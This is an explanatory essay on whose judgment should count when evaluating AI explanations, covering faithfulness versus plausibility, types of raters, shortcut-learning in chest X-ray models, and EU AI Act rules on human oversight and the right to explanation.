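# Whose judgment should count when people evaluate AI explanations

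## How people are asked to judge AI explanations

Researchers in the field of explainable AI try to give people reasons for the outputs of machine-learning models. A modern model computes each output from a very large set of numbers that nobody can usefully read, so researchers build explanation methods, which take a model and one of its outputs and produce a reason for that output that a person can follow. One way to evaluate an explanation is to show it to people, called raters, and judge it by their ratings, predictions or decisions.

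A rater may be a domain expert (such as a radiologist for chest X-rays), an AI expert who knows how the model or the explanation method works, or a lay rater with neither kind of training, typically someone doing paid tasks on a website such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. Much of the trouble with evaluating explanations arises because the rater is often not a deployment overseer, the person who will review, accept or override the system's outputs in actual use.

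### One X-ray, five explanations

Consider a model that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia. Researchers have studied such models for years: Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to see how well they carry over from one hospital system to another. Suppose this model also takes a few entries from the patient's record. It gives one patient a pneumonia score of 0.85, where its average score is 0.10, and flags the case. (The patient is imaginary, and so are the numbers.)

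A feature-importance list gives each input a number for its contribution to the score. LIME, a common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in the formula become the importance scores. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) points out that these scores describe the model only for cases close to this patient's. SHAP, the other common method, uses a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the payout is 0.75, the gap between this patient's score and the average score. SHAP might assign 0.45 of it to a cloudy patch in the right lung, 0.20 to low blood oxygen and 0.10 to fever.

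Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, call this adding-up property completeness. For a model f, a patient x, a baseline x̂ and d features with importance scores a₁ to a_d, it requires that

f(x) − f(x̂) = a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d.

That is one equation with d unknowns, so infinitely many lists satisfy it, and each method needs further assumptions to pick one. Two respectable methods can therefore give different lists for the same patient, and there is no known correct list to check them against.

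A heat map is the same sort of list, with one score per pixel, drawn as colour over the image. Grad-CAM, a popular way to make heat maps, uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. This layer produces a stack of coarse maps, each marking where a pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each map by how strongly the pneumonia score responds to small changes in it, adds the weighted maps together and discards the negative values. The radiologist sees the result as a red patch over part of the lung.

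A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, the model would not have flagged a patient if their blood oxygen had been 97 percent instead of 89.

A written rationale is a short prose explanation, such as "The right lower lung shows a cloudy area typical of infection." Language models can write one before answering, as step-by-step reasoning, or afterwards, as a justification. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both kinds in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* and found no clear advantage for step-by-step reasoning.

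The last kind of explanation is the reasoning summary. Many current language models write long working notes before they answer. Companies usually hide these notes from users, as the programmer Armin Ronacher noted in August 2026, although models with downloadable weights reveal them. Users may get a summary of the notes instead. OpenAI's documentation recommends such summaries for debugging and for understanding the model's reasoning, according to a passage quoted in the forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. A summary may mislead a rater about the model's computation, either because the notes misdescribe the computation or because the summary misdescribes the notes.

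### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, while plausibility is how well it fits what a person already believes about the subject. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two or didn't make clear which they were measuring. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

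A heat map of an X-ray can look right to a doctor and still misrepresent how the model works. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes models that did well on X-rays from their own dataset but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, which suggests that they relied on quirks of the source as well as signs of disease. Suppose the pneumonia model has a similar fault. One hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that stamps a small label in the corner of the image, and the label drives the score. A faithful heat map would highlight the label, which would look absurd to a radiologist who didn't know about it. Given only that heat map and one that highlights the cloudy patch, the radiologist would have good reason to prefer the second, even though it is wrong about the model.

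Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". In their view, a rating of an explanation's quality measures its plausibility, no matter who gives the rating. Their worst case is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached that prediction.

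### Opinions, predictions and decisions

That argument applies to ratings of quality, but researchers can ask a rater for other things.

The easiest judgment to collect is an opinion. The rater either scores an explanation on a scale or picks the better of two, a method that Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call binary forced choice in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Recent studies still ask for opinions. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 Prolific participants stood in for online shoppers and compared two explanations of why a model had marked a review as fake, one that highlighted words and one in written prose. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 12 Prolific participants judged explanations of a fact-checking model's verdicts. The researchers labelled the alternatives A, B and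 C so that participants could not guess which one they were meant to like. Neutral labels are a sensible way to remove one bias, but the answers are still opinions.

Predicting a model's output is harder for raters but more informative. In forward simulation, the rater sees an input and predicts what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the rater sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, and predicts the output for an altered version of the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim originally had the rater say what must change to get a different output, but the prediction version is easier to run with many people, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) adopts it. For the pneumonia model, a rater might see the heat map and then predict the output for the same X-ray with the corner label painted out. A rater who saw the faithful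 heat map should predict this well.

The details of such a test matter. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran one in four phases with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Each student studied 16 examples of the model's behaviour, predicted its outputs on new cases, restudied the same 16 examples with explanations added, and predicted again. The change in accuracy measured what the explanations contributed. For the forward test, the researchers kept the explained examples separate from the test cases, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability and would reveal the answer. They also balanced cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. Without that balance, a rater who knows the subject can score well by ignoring the explanation and giving the true answer, and a radiologist would be especially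 likely to do so.

Few of the five explanation methods tested on movie reviews and income records clearly helped. LIME raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points on the income records. A method that explains a case by showing a similar one raised accuracy by about 9.5 points on counterfactual tests. The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict which ones helped.

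Hong and Roth applied the prediction measure to a language model's own explanations. Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to altered trivia questions, and overall accuracy went from 61.4 percent without the explanation to 63.4 percent with it. The change ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 6, depending on how the researchers had altered the question, so the test's results partly reflect the choice of question.

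Researchers now often use another model as the predictor, since models cost less than people and do not get tired, but this may not measure the same thing as using people. Hong and Roth's substitute model matched the human predictions about 60 percent of the time, where a coin flip would have matched half. Results can also depend on which model is used. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test with five predictor models of different strengths, in which explanations from specially trained models helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones. The explanations contained specific, confidently worded counterfactuals that were often wrong.

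Asking people to make a decision comes closest to testing what explanations are for. For example, a radiologist diagnoses patients with the model's flag and explanation on the screen, and researchers compare those diagnoses with the truth and with diagnoses made without the explanation. This shows reliance, meaning whether people act on the model's output. People can over-rely on the model by accepting a wrong flag or under-rely on it by rejecting a right one.

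Better decisions still do not show that an explanation is faithful, as a system invented by Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrates. It explains a text model's outputs by highlighting random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, yet the highlights contain nothing about how the model reached its answer. The example is deliberately extreme but sound. A decision test shows that an explanation is useful, which is often what a hospital wants to know, but it can't show that the explanation is true.

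### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how close they come to real use, and most later work borrows their terms.

Functionally-grounded evaluation replaces human raters with a formal measure that stands in for quality, such as the number of features in the explanation, on the assumption that shorter explanations are clearer. For a heat map, a researcher could erase the highlighted part of the X-ray and check whether the pneumonia score falls. This comes closer to measuring faithfulness than any rating does, though Wang and colleagues warn that erasing part of an input also damages it, so a drop in the score may come from the damage. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this kind of evaluation suited methods too immature for human tests, experiments that would be unethical on people, and kinds of model that human tests had already shown to be understandable.

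Human-grounded evaluation asks real people, who can be lay raters, to do a simplified task. For example, crowdworkers might see easy images with heat maps and predict the model's label. This lets researchers recruit many raters at low cost and control conditions, such as time pressure, that they could not control in a real clinic.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the example of doctors diagnosing patients. They allowed a shortened version of the task so that more experts would be willing to take part, and they proposed a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a person helps with the same task. Asking a radiologist to rate a heat map out of five does not qualify because, although the radiologist is a real user, rating heat maps is not part of the job.

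The simpler levels of evaluation are worth running only if their results carry over to tests in real applications, and Doshi-Velez and Kim listed whether they do as an open problem. They imagined a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and measured performance in each cell. Patterns in the table would show which simple tests can replace which real ones. They also conceded that filling the table would take a lot of resources, because every cell needs an evaluation in a real application.

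### Whom researchers have asked

Mostly, nobody. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract suggesting that people had taken part in the evaluation. The team read those, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested an explanation on people. That is 54 percent of the papers that seemed to promise a test and 0.7 percent of the whole collection. (The paper is a little untidy. Its separate counts of published papers and preprints add up to 18,233, and one passage gives the 54 percent as 56. The 0.7 percent survives either way.)

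The true share is probably higher. The search looked for "user" or "human" just before a word such as "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Cappuccio and colleagues, who included only papers with a user study, found 146 on explanation interfaces alone. Suh and colleagues answer that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to just 7 percent. They also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated with users, well above 7 percent but still a small minority.

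Some of the 128 papers that did use raters had weak evaluations. Thirteen didn't give the number of participants. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for pilots, doctors or security specialists, and several relied on two or three domain experts. Many didn't disclose the participants' expertise or their relationship to the researchers, which matters if the raters are the researchers' colleagues. Some of the questions were also poor. For example, raters were asked to say yes or no to whether something was explainable, or to choose between the new method's explanation and a rival one with grammatical errors.

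*SPHERE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 systems that people use through an interface to a language model, found much the same in a neighbouring field. These were not explanation studies, so the figures are only indirect evidence. Thirteen of the papers from natural-language-processing venues had user evaluations, and three of those recruited domain experts. The others used crowdworkers and students or gave no details of their users' backgrounds. Five of the 39 papers had more than 30 participants. Of the 25 that measured the effect on users in numbers, eight reported only ratings on a scale.

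Medical studies seem to do better, at least in recruiting participants with relevant knowledge. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found participants with medical training in 75 of 82 user studies. They had already excluded 18 papers because the participants lacked relevant knowledge, so 75 of 100 is a fairer figure, though still high. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 participants or fewer. The most common type of explanation was feature importance, used in 58 of the 82 studies. The reviewers could identify only nine of the 116 participant groups as having knowledge of both medicine and machine learning.

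Outside medicine, how often studies involve experts depends on which papers a reviewer collects. Domain experts were the largest group of intended users in the studies Cappuccio and colleagues collected, which lean towards health and finance, while *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) classifies the vast majority of studies as recruiting non-experts. Cappuccio and colleagues also found that their studies measured trust 33 times and task performance 14 times.

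Many studies don't report what their participants knew. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covers 121 studies, of which 57 reported participants' knowledge of the subject and 34 reported their knowledge of AI. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies*, researchers who do report expertise mostly let participants rate their own. The survey recommends more objective evidence, such as certifications or years of experience.

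Studies of AI explanations are short of experts partly because some experts decline to take part. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an application-grounded study with sleep scorers, the specialists who mark up overnight recordings of sleeping patients. The researchers recruited eight scorers, but a significant number of others declined, mainly because they feared that AI would take their jobs or that the study would make their expert knowledge public.

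## Which people could be asked, and the case for each

Before researchers recruit experts to evaluate explanations, they have to decide what those people should be expert in. "Expertise" can mean at least three kinds of knowledge here, and few people have all of them.

A radiologist's knowledge of the subject covers what pneumonia looks like on an X-ray, what else can look like it, and which findings would change the treatment. Knowledge of AI covers how models and explanation methods behave. For instance, someone who knows that Grad-CAM's maps are coarse won't assume that the edge of the red patch marks the edge of anything in the lung. Knowledge of the job covers how many flags come up on a shift where the system will run, how much time the person reading them has, and what happens to a patient after someone dismisses a flag.

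Understanding why the faulty pneumonia model relies on the corner label takes a radiologist, an AI expert and someone who works on the ward. The radiologist knows that a printed label is not a sign of disease. The AI expert knows that models often learn shortcuts of this sort. The ward worker knows that the portable machine goes to the sickest patients, which is why the label predicts pneumonia. Working alone, any of them could see a heat map that highlights the label and mistake the highlight for a glitch.

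What people know is also separate from why they want an explanation. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) take this distinction from earlier work by Suresh and colleagues in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*. A radiologist might use the pneumonia model to treat a patient today and help the hospital audit it next month, with the same knowledge but different needs.

### Three hard cases

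Most studies would count a radiologist with twenty years' experience as the ideal rater, even one who has never used the tool. Such a radiologist can tell whether the red patch on the heat map covers something that looks like pneumonia, but doesn't know whether the tool flags every patient with an old scar, or whether anyone will have time to look at the map on a busy night.

A machine-learning engineer looking at the same heat map can propose a useful test, such as painting out the highlighted area and running the model again, and may notice that the map barely changes from one patient to the next. But the engineer can't tell an infection from the normal shadow of the heart, so they can't judge whether the highlighted area is a good reason for the flag.

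The nurse who overrides the alert every day is the hardest case. A study that ranked people by qualifications would place the nurse below the radiologist, yet the nurse is the only one of the three who is already a deployment overseer. Suppose the system raises 100 alerts in a month, five of the flagged patients have pneumonia, and the nurse overrides every alert. The nurse was right 95 times, but five sick patients got no help from the system. The overrides alone don't show whether the nurse has learned that most alerts are wrong or has stopped reading them. To find out, the hospital would have to check whether the nurse overrides wrong alerts more often than right ones. In this example, the nurse overrides both at the same rate. And if nobody tells the nurse how the patients fared, the nurse may have learned very little about the system from a year of daily use.

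### Does AI training make a better judge?

People who have studied AI might be harder to fool, at least about AI. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 undergraduates taking an AI course with 83 Amazon Mechanical Turk crowdworkers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. A test confirmed that the groups differed in knowledge. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education.

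The participants imagined that they were stranded space explorers who relied on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched six videos in which three robots succeeded and failed. All three robots took identical actions because the same program controlled them. The program used Q-learning, a method in which software learns a number, called a Q-value, for each possible action in each situation. The Q-value estimates how much reward will follow the action, and the program picks the action with the highest Q-value.

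The robots differed only in their running commentary. One gave reasons in everyday English, generated by a translation model trained on human explanations, so they resembled what a person might say while doing the same task. Another only announced its moves ("I will move right"). The last displayed its raw Q-values without indicating what the numbers were or which action each belonged to. Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, and on their own confidence in each robot's ability and willingness to give it a second chance. They also wrote down their reasons.

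With both groups pooled, the robot that gave reasons ranked highest. Its odds of a higher ranking were 5.5 times those of the announcing robot, whose odds were 2.66 times those of the number robot. Participants therefore preferred commentary that imitated human reasoning to commentary taken directly from the computation.

The groups disagreed about the other two robots. The AI students ranked the number robot as more intelligent than the announcing robot, though they found the number robot harder to understand. The crowdworkers preferred the announcing robot to the number robot on every measure except intelligence, where they had no significant preference among the three robots.

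Their written answers show why. Many AI students took the numbers as a sign that the robot had a method, and thought they could use them to debug it. One believed they could get something out of the patterns with just pen and paper. Only a few worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and even fewer guessed what the numbers measured. But the numbers, which were Q-values, would not have helped much with debugging, because they show that the program rates one action above another, and the program keeps no record of why.

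Some crowdworkers took their own confusion about the number robot (NR) as a sign of its intelligence. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent." Others thought that numbers were more precise and less subjective than words. Crowdworkers also read meaning into the announcing robot that its designers had not intended. They took the match between its words and movements as a sign that it was working properly, although the two matched just as well in the videos where it failed.

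Ehsan and colleagues conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons, and that the AI students had more of it. The written answers support the first claim well, but the rankings are weaker evidence. The AI students ranked the number robot significantly higher than the crowdworkers did for confidence, understandability and a second chance, but not for intelligence. The crowdworkers' tie on intelligence is consistent with faith in numbers but doesn't show that they had much of it. The students were right that an algorithm produced the numbers, but they mistakenly gave one robot extra credit for it after watching all three do the same thing.

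The study has other limits. The robot that gave reasons also made jokes, and participants wrote that they liked its personality, so its reasons were only part of why they preferred it. The participants with AI training were undergraduates, not working engineers. The researchers could not randomly assign AI education, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as familiarity with technology. No participant was a domain expert or a deployment overseer, and none had to make a decision using the commentary. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat AI training as protection against a bad explanation, because learning to work with numbers made meaningless ones more attractive to the students.

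### Four answers

The case for asking domain experts is that an explanation should give good reasons for an output, and domain experts know which reasons are good in their field.

Radiologists are trained to recognise reasons that would justify a diagnosis, not the reasons that produced a model's output, so they may prefer a plausible explanation to a faithful one. This objection seems decisive against using domain experts as the only judges. But once someone has established by other means that an explanation is faithful, a domain expert is the right person to decide whether the model's reasons are good.

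Others would ask the people who oversee the AI system in deployment. On this view, an explanation is a tool for helping someone accept right outputs and reject wrong ones. Whether it helps depends on that person's knowledge, habits and available time, so researchers should test it on the people who will use it, as some have done with fraud analysts.

But overseers may be badly placed to notice when an explanation misleads them. If a confident paragraph persuades the nurse to accept a false alert, she or he will probably remember it as helpful. An overseer with a long queue also has a reason to like whatever clears it fastest. These objections apply to asking overseers for their opinions, and much less to measuring their decisions. Suitable overseers may also be hard to find, because a new system has no experienced ones yet and those of an old system may have adapted to its faults.

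A third answer is that the people affected by a decision should have the final word. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of a model's output, that person should be able to contest the refusal, and to do that they need an explanation they can understand and act on. An explanation that only a specialist can use doesn't meet that need, even if it is accurate. The applicant may also know something that nobody at the bank does, for example that the income figure on file is two years out of date.

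Yet an applicant can't tell a faithful explanation from an invented one, and the bank may prefer whichever produces fewer complaints. Suppose the bank says the loan would have been approved with 3,000 euros more in yearly income, when the model's decision was based on the applicant's postcode. Applicants might rate this explanation highly because it is clear, polite and easy to act on, but anyone who follows it will spend a year raising their income without improving their chances. Researchers would do better to plant errors in imaginary loan files and test which explanations help people find them.

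The last option is to ask nobody for an opinion. If ratings measure only plausibility, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, they are not evidence of faithfulness. Researchers should instead alter the input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies, or give people the explanation and measure whether their decisions improve.

This is right for faithfulness, but researchers still have to decide whom to ask. If they measure decisions, they need people to make them, and crowdworkers' decisions may not predict radiologists'. Someone also has to choose what counts as a good outcome. A hospital might count missed cases of pneumonia, hours of staff time or unnecessary courses of antibiotics, and one explanation could reduce the first but increase the other two. No test of the model can settle how to weigh these outcomes, and patients and staff have a claim to be heard on that question.

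### What the explanation is for

Each answer fits some purposes better than others. An engineer fixing the pneumonia model and a nurse deciding whether to call a doctor need different things from an explanation. To find out how much these needs differ, Liao and colleagues surveyed 35 people who work on explainable AI, mostly researchers, and 32 crowdworkers with experience of investing. Participants rated how important 12 possible qualities of an explanation were for each of several uses, on a five-point scale.

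Each expert considered one of five applications, including loan assessment, medical diagnosis and hiring. The qualities that experts rated highly varied significantly with the explanation's use, but not with the application. With only about seven experts per application, the survey could easily have missed a difference between, for example, medicine and lending. The crowdworkers first completed a training task that taught them what each quality meant. They considered only an investment assistant and skipped the questions about improving a model.

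Translucence is openness about an explanation's limits, such as the conditions under which it holds. Stability means that similar cases get similar explanations. The scores below combine both groups' ratings, except for debugging, which only experts rated. The survey covered what an explanation needs, while the last column is based on who can check each quality.

| Purpose | Qualities rated most important (out of 5) | How to check them |
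|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Faithfulness 4.61, stability 4.27, communicating uncertainty 4.24 | Tests on the model, which AI experts can design |
| Oversight of individual decisions | Communicating uncertainty 4.31, translucence 4.24, faithfulness 4.22 | Overseers' decisions, with the model's actual errors as the benchmark |
| Contesting a decision | Not surveyed; for auditing, faithfulness 4.66, translucence 4.36, completeness 4.28 | Tests on the model, then affected people's success in finding errors |
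| Learning about the subject | Stability 4.27, faithfulness 4.24, comprehensibility 4.19 | Tests on the model, domain experts' knowledge of the facts, and learners' later performance |

Participants rated faithfulness near the top for every purpose, but they would accept less of it for some. For people first learning what a system can do, participants rated comprehensibility at 4.24 and faithfulness at 4.10. One expert explained that leaving out some details might help newcomers. For auditing, participants rated faithfulness clearly above everything else. A simplified heat map might therefore be fine for training new staff but unacceptable for investigating a missed diagnosis.

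Liao and colleagues mention contesting a decision as one of the purposes in Suresh and colleagues' scheme, but it was not among the uses that survey participants rated. Auditing is the closest use they did rate, but it is not very close, since an auditor has time, training and access to the system, while a refused applicant usually has only a letter to go on.

Experts and crowdworkers mostly agreed, and the survey found no significant difference in how their priorities shifted between uses. But they disagreed about some qualities. For adjusting a system to one's own needs, crowdworkers rated personalisation 4.09 and experts rated it 2.94. For making decisions, experts rated the ability to ask follow-up questions highest, at 4.29, while crowdworkers rated it 3.81. Liao and colleagues suggest that experts imagined users digging for answers, whereas users would rather have the system work out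 what they need. If so, experts who choose the criteria for everyone else may build the wrong thing, even when they understand the technology.

Both groups put little weight on coherence, the survey's term for agreement with what a person already knows, which is close to plausibility. Experts gave it 3.23 on average and crowdworkers 3.71. People apparently don't think they want explanations that agree with them. We don't know whether they would choose differently with a real explanation in front of them, because nobody in the survey had to use one for any of these purposes. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against taking the exact numbers too seriously. The survey is better evidence for considering the purpose first than for any particular ranking.

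### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules on the people who oversee high-risk AI systems and the people those systems affect. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or bank, the deployer.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output when necessary. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. This last requirement is modest, since people can know about a bias and still have it. Article 14 also mentions tools that overseers may use to interpret the output, but it sets no test for whether those tools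 work.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. It doesn't specify whether competence means knowledge of the subject, of AI or of the job. A hospital could read this as requiring radiologists, or nurses who have taken a course on the tool. The requirement of authority is sensible, because a nurse who understands an alert but isn't allowed to override it can't oversee the tool.

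The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened the Act's general rule on staff knowledge in July 2026. Article 4 had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it postponed both.

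The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. It is 2 August 2028 for systems classed as high-risk under the product-safety laws in Annex I. The European Union said it delayed the requirements because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

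Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people affected by certain AI-based decisions a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person considers the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer. Stanciu (2025), a lawyer, describes this in the talk *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* as the only right that the Act gives to affected people.

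The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This falls short of a right to see how the model computed its output. A bank might comply by telling an applicant that a credit model produced a score, that a member of staff reviewed it, and that existing debts weighed most heavily. The article does not specify who must find the explanation clear. Since its purpose is to inform the affected person, the natural test seems to be whether that person understands it. A bank that tested its explanations only on its own analysts would not find this out.

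The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own still apply from 2 August 2026. The right in Article 86 therefore formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether someone refused a loan can use the right before then.

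The patient with the pneumonia flag is in a weaker position. A model that reads chest X-rays would normally be high-risk under Annex I as a medical device, so the hospital's duty to choose competent overseers would start in August 2028. The European Commission may limit the provider's design duties under Article 14 where medical-device law already gives equal protection. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it would give the patient no right to an explanation.

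## Why experts may reward explanations that are plausible but wrong about the model

The usual argument for letting domain experts judge explanations is that they know the right reasons for a decision in their field and that a good explanation gives the right reasons, so they can recognise a good one.

The first premise is mostly true. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the untested illustration that technical terms may convince a lay reader that a medical explanation is sound, while a doctor would spot its flawed reasoning or invented facts. The argument would work if the question were whether a paragraph about pneumonia is good medicine.

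The second premise is flawed. Radiologists know the reasons that justify a diagnosis, but a good explanation has to give the reasons the model used, and a radiologist's training doesn't reveal those. The argument looks valid only because it uses "the right reasons" to mean both.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the same objection to automatic scores that compare explanations with human knowledge. What people know about a subject is independent of the model, so the comparison gives no useful information about how the model works.

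When a model reasons as an expert would, explanations that seem plausible to experts are also accurate about the model. But a hospital that already knew its model reasoned this way would have much less need for explanations.

### A model that reads the marker

The imaginary pneumonia model that relies on a label in the corner of the X-ray resembles a real case. Radiology technicians put a small metal token in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and found that it had learned to detect these tokens, which often differed between hospitals.

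In the X-ray data that Zech and colleagues studied, the hospital was a strong clue to the diagnosis. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health. The researchers measured performance as the chance that a model scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing gets 0.5. Sorting the X-rays by hospital alone got 0.861. A pneumonia model trained on images from both hospitals got 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from a third.

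This doesn't prove that the pneumonia model used the token. Most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so the shortcut may have been spread across the whole image, where a heat map would not show it clearly. People can also miss such cues for a long time. The team's networks could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100 percent accuracy. The researchers realised only after going through images by hand that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that one department's images were stored with the colours inverted.

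*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes a more direct test. Heat maps of the COVID-19 models often highlighted the left-right markers, so the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. Adding a marker of the kind more common in positive images raised the model's predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This confirmed that the highlighted markers affected the predictions, without anyone having to judge whether the heat maps looked reasonable.

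Suppose a model relies on a marker in the image instead of the lungs. If a hospital let its radiologists choose the explanation method, they would probably prefer heat maps that highlight the lungs over ones that highlight the marker, and the hospital would adopt the method that hides the model's fault.

A radiologist who objects to the marker is still raising a problem the hospital needs to know about. But the problem is with the model, and a questionnaire about explanations will record the objection as a criticism of the explanation method. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of evaluation practice, reports a similar complaint from earlier work that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable tests the model's accuracy, not the explanation's faithfulness to the model.

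Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-made answer keys, because a method should be able to explain a wrong output as well as a right one. If radiologists outline the pneumonia in a thousand X-rays, their outlines show where the disease is, but the model may have based its output on other parts of the images.

### Scoring explanations by plausibility

Researchers still evaluate AI explanations by comparing them with human ones. In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) call this similarity plausibility. People can rate it directly, or a program can calculate, for example, how much of a heat map falls inside a doctor's outline of a tumour. The paper cites a review of 312 papers that introduced explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 with a numerical evaluation, 62 scored plausibility,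 more than any other of the 12 criteria in the review. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a later review, still lists plausibility among the qualities that explanations should have, partly because it helps people accept them.

Jin and colleagues want researchers to stop choosing explanation methods by how closely they resemble an expert's reasoning. They think explanations should expose faults, as peer review or a political opposition does. Rewarding resemblance gives a method's designers a reason to make faults harder to see.

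In one illustration of the danger, a model is right 90 percent of the time. A hospital switches to a more plausible explanation method, and doctors accept an extra 5 percent of outputs. If the new explanations are just as plausible for wrong outputs as for right ones, a tenth of those extra acceptances are mistakes, or 0.5 percent of all cases. The other nine tenths are right outputs that the doctors would otherwise have rejected, so whether patients end up worse off depends on how good the doctors' own judgment was.

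Jin and colleagues also reanalysed two sets of data. In the first, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 scans each, saw the AI's grade with a heat map, and then gave a final grade. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 when the final grade agreed with the AI's and 3.82 when it didn't. After adjusting for how easy each scan was, Jin and colleagues estimate that a plausible heat map raised the chance of agreement from 77 to 94 percent. The causal claim is shaky, because surgeons who had already reached the same grade as the AI may have rated its heat map higher for that reason.

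The second set covered 16 explanation methods applied to the same tumour-grading models. Jin and colleagues called an explanation misleading if its plausibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeded the model's probability for the correct answer by more than 0.75. Methods with higher average plausibility tended to give misleading explanations more often, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. All 16 methods explained the same outputs, so they could differ only on the plausibility part of the definition. A more plausible method was almost certain to produce more misleading cases unless its plausibility fell when the model was wrong. Evidently it didn't fall enough to prevent this, which is useful to know, but the study doesn't show that anyone was misled.

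### What plausibility is good for

Doctors have to decide whether to accept a model's output before they know whether it is right. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) argues that plausibility helps with this, since an explanation that makes no medical sense is a reason to suspect an error. If a faithful heat map highlights the corner of the X-ray, the radiologist should ignore the model's flag. Lay raters can't do this nearly as well, because they don't know what belongs in a lung. The paper also treats faithfulness as a prerequisite, and its argument depends on this, because an implausible explanation is a warning about the model only if the explanation is faithful.

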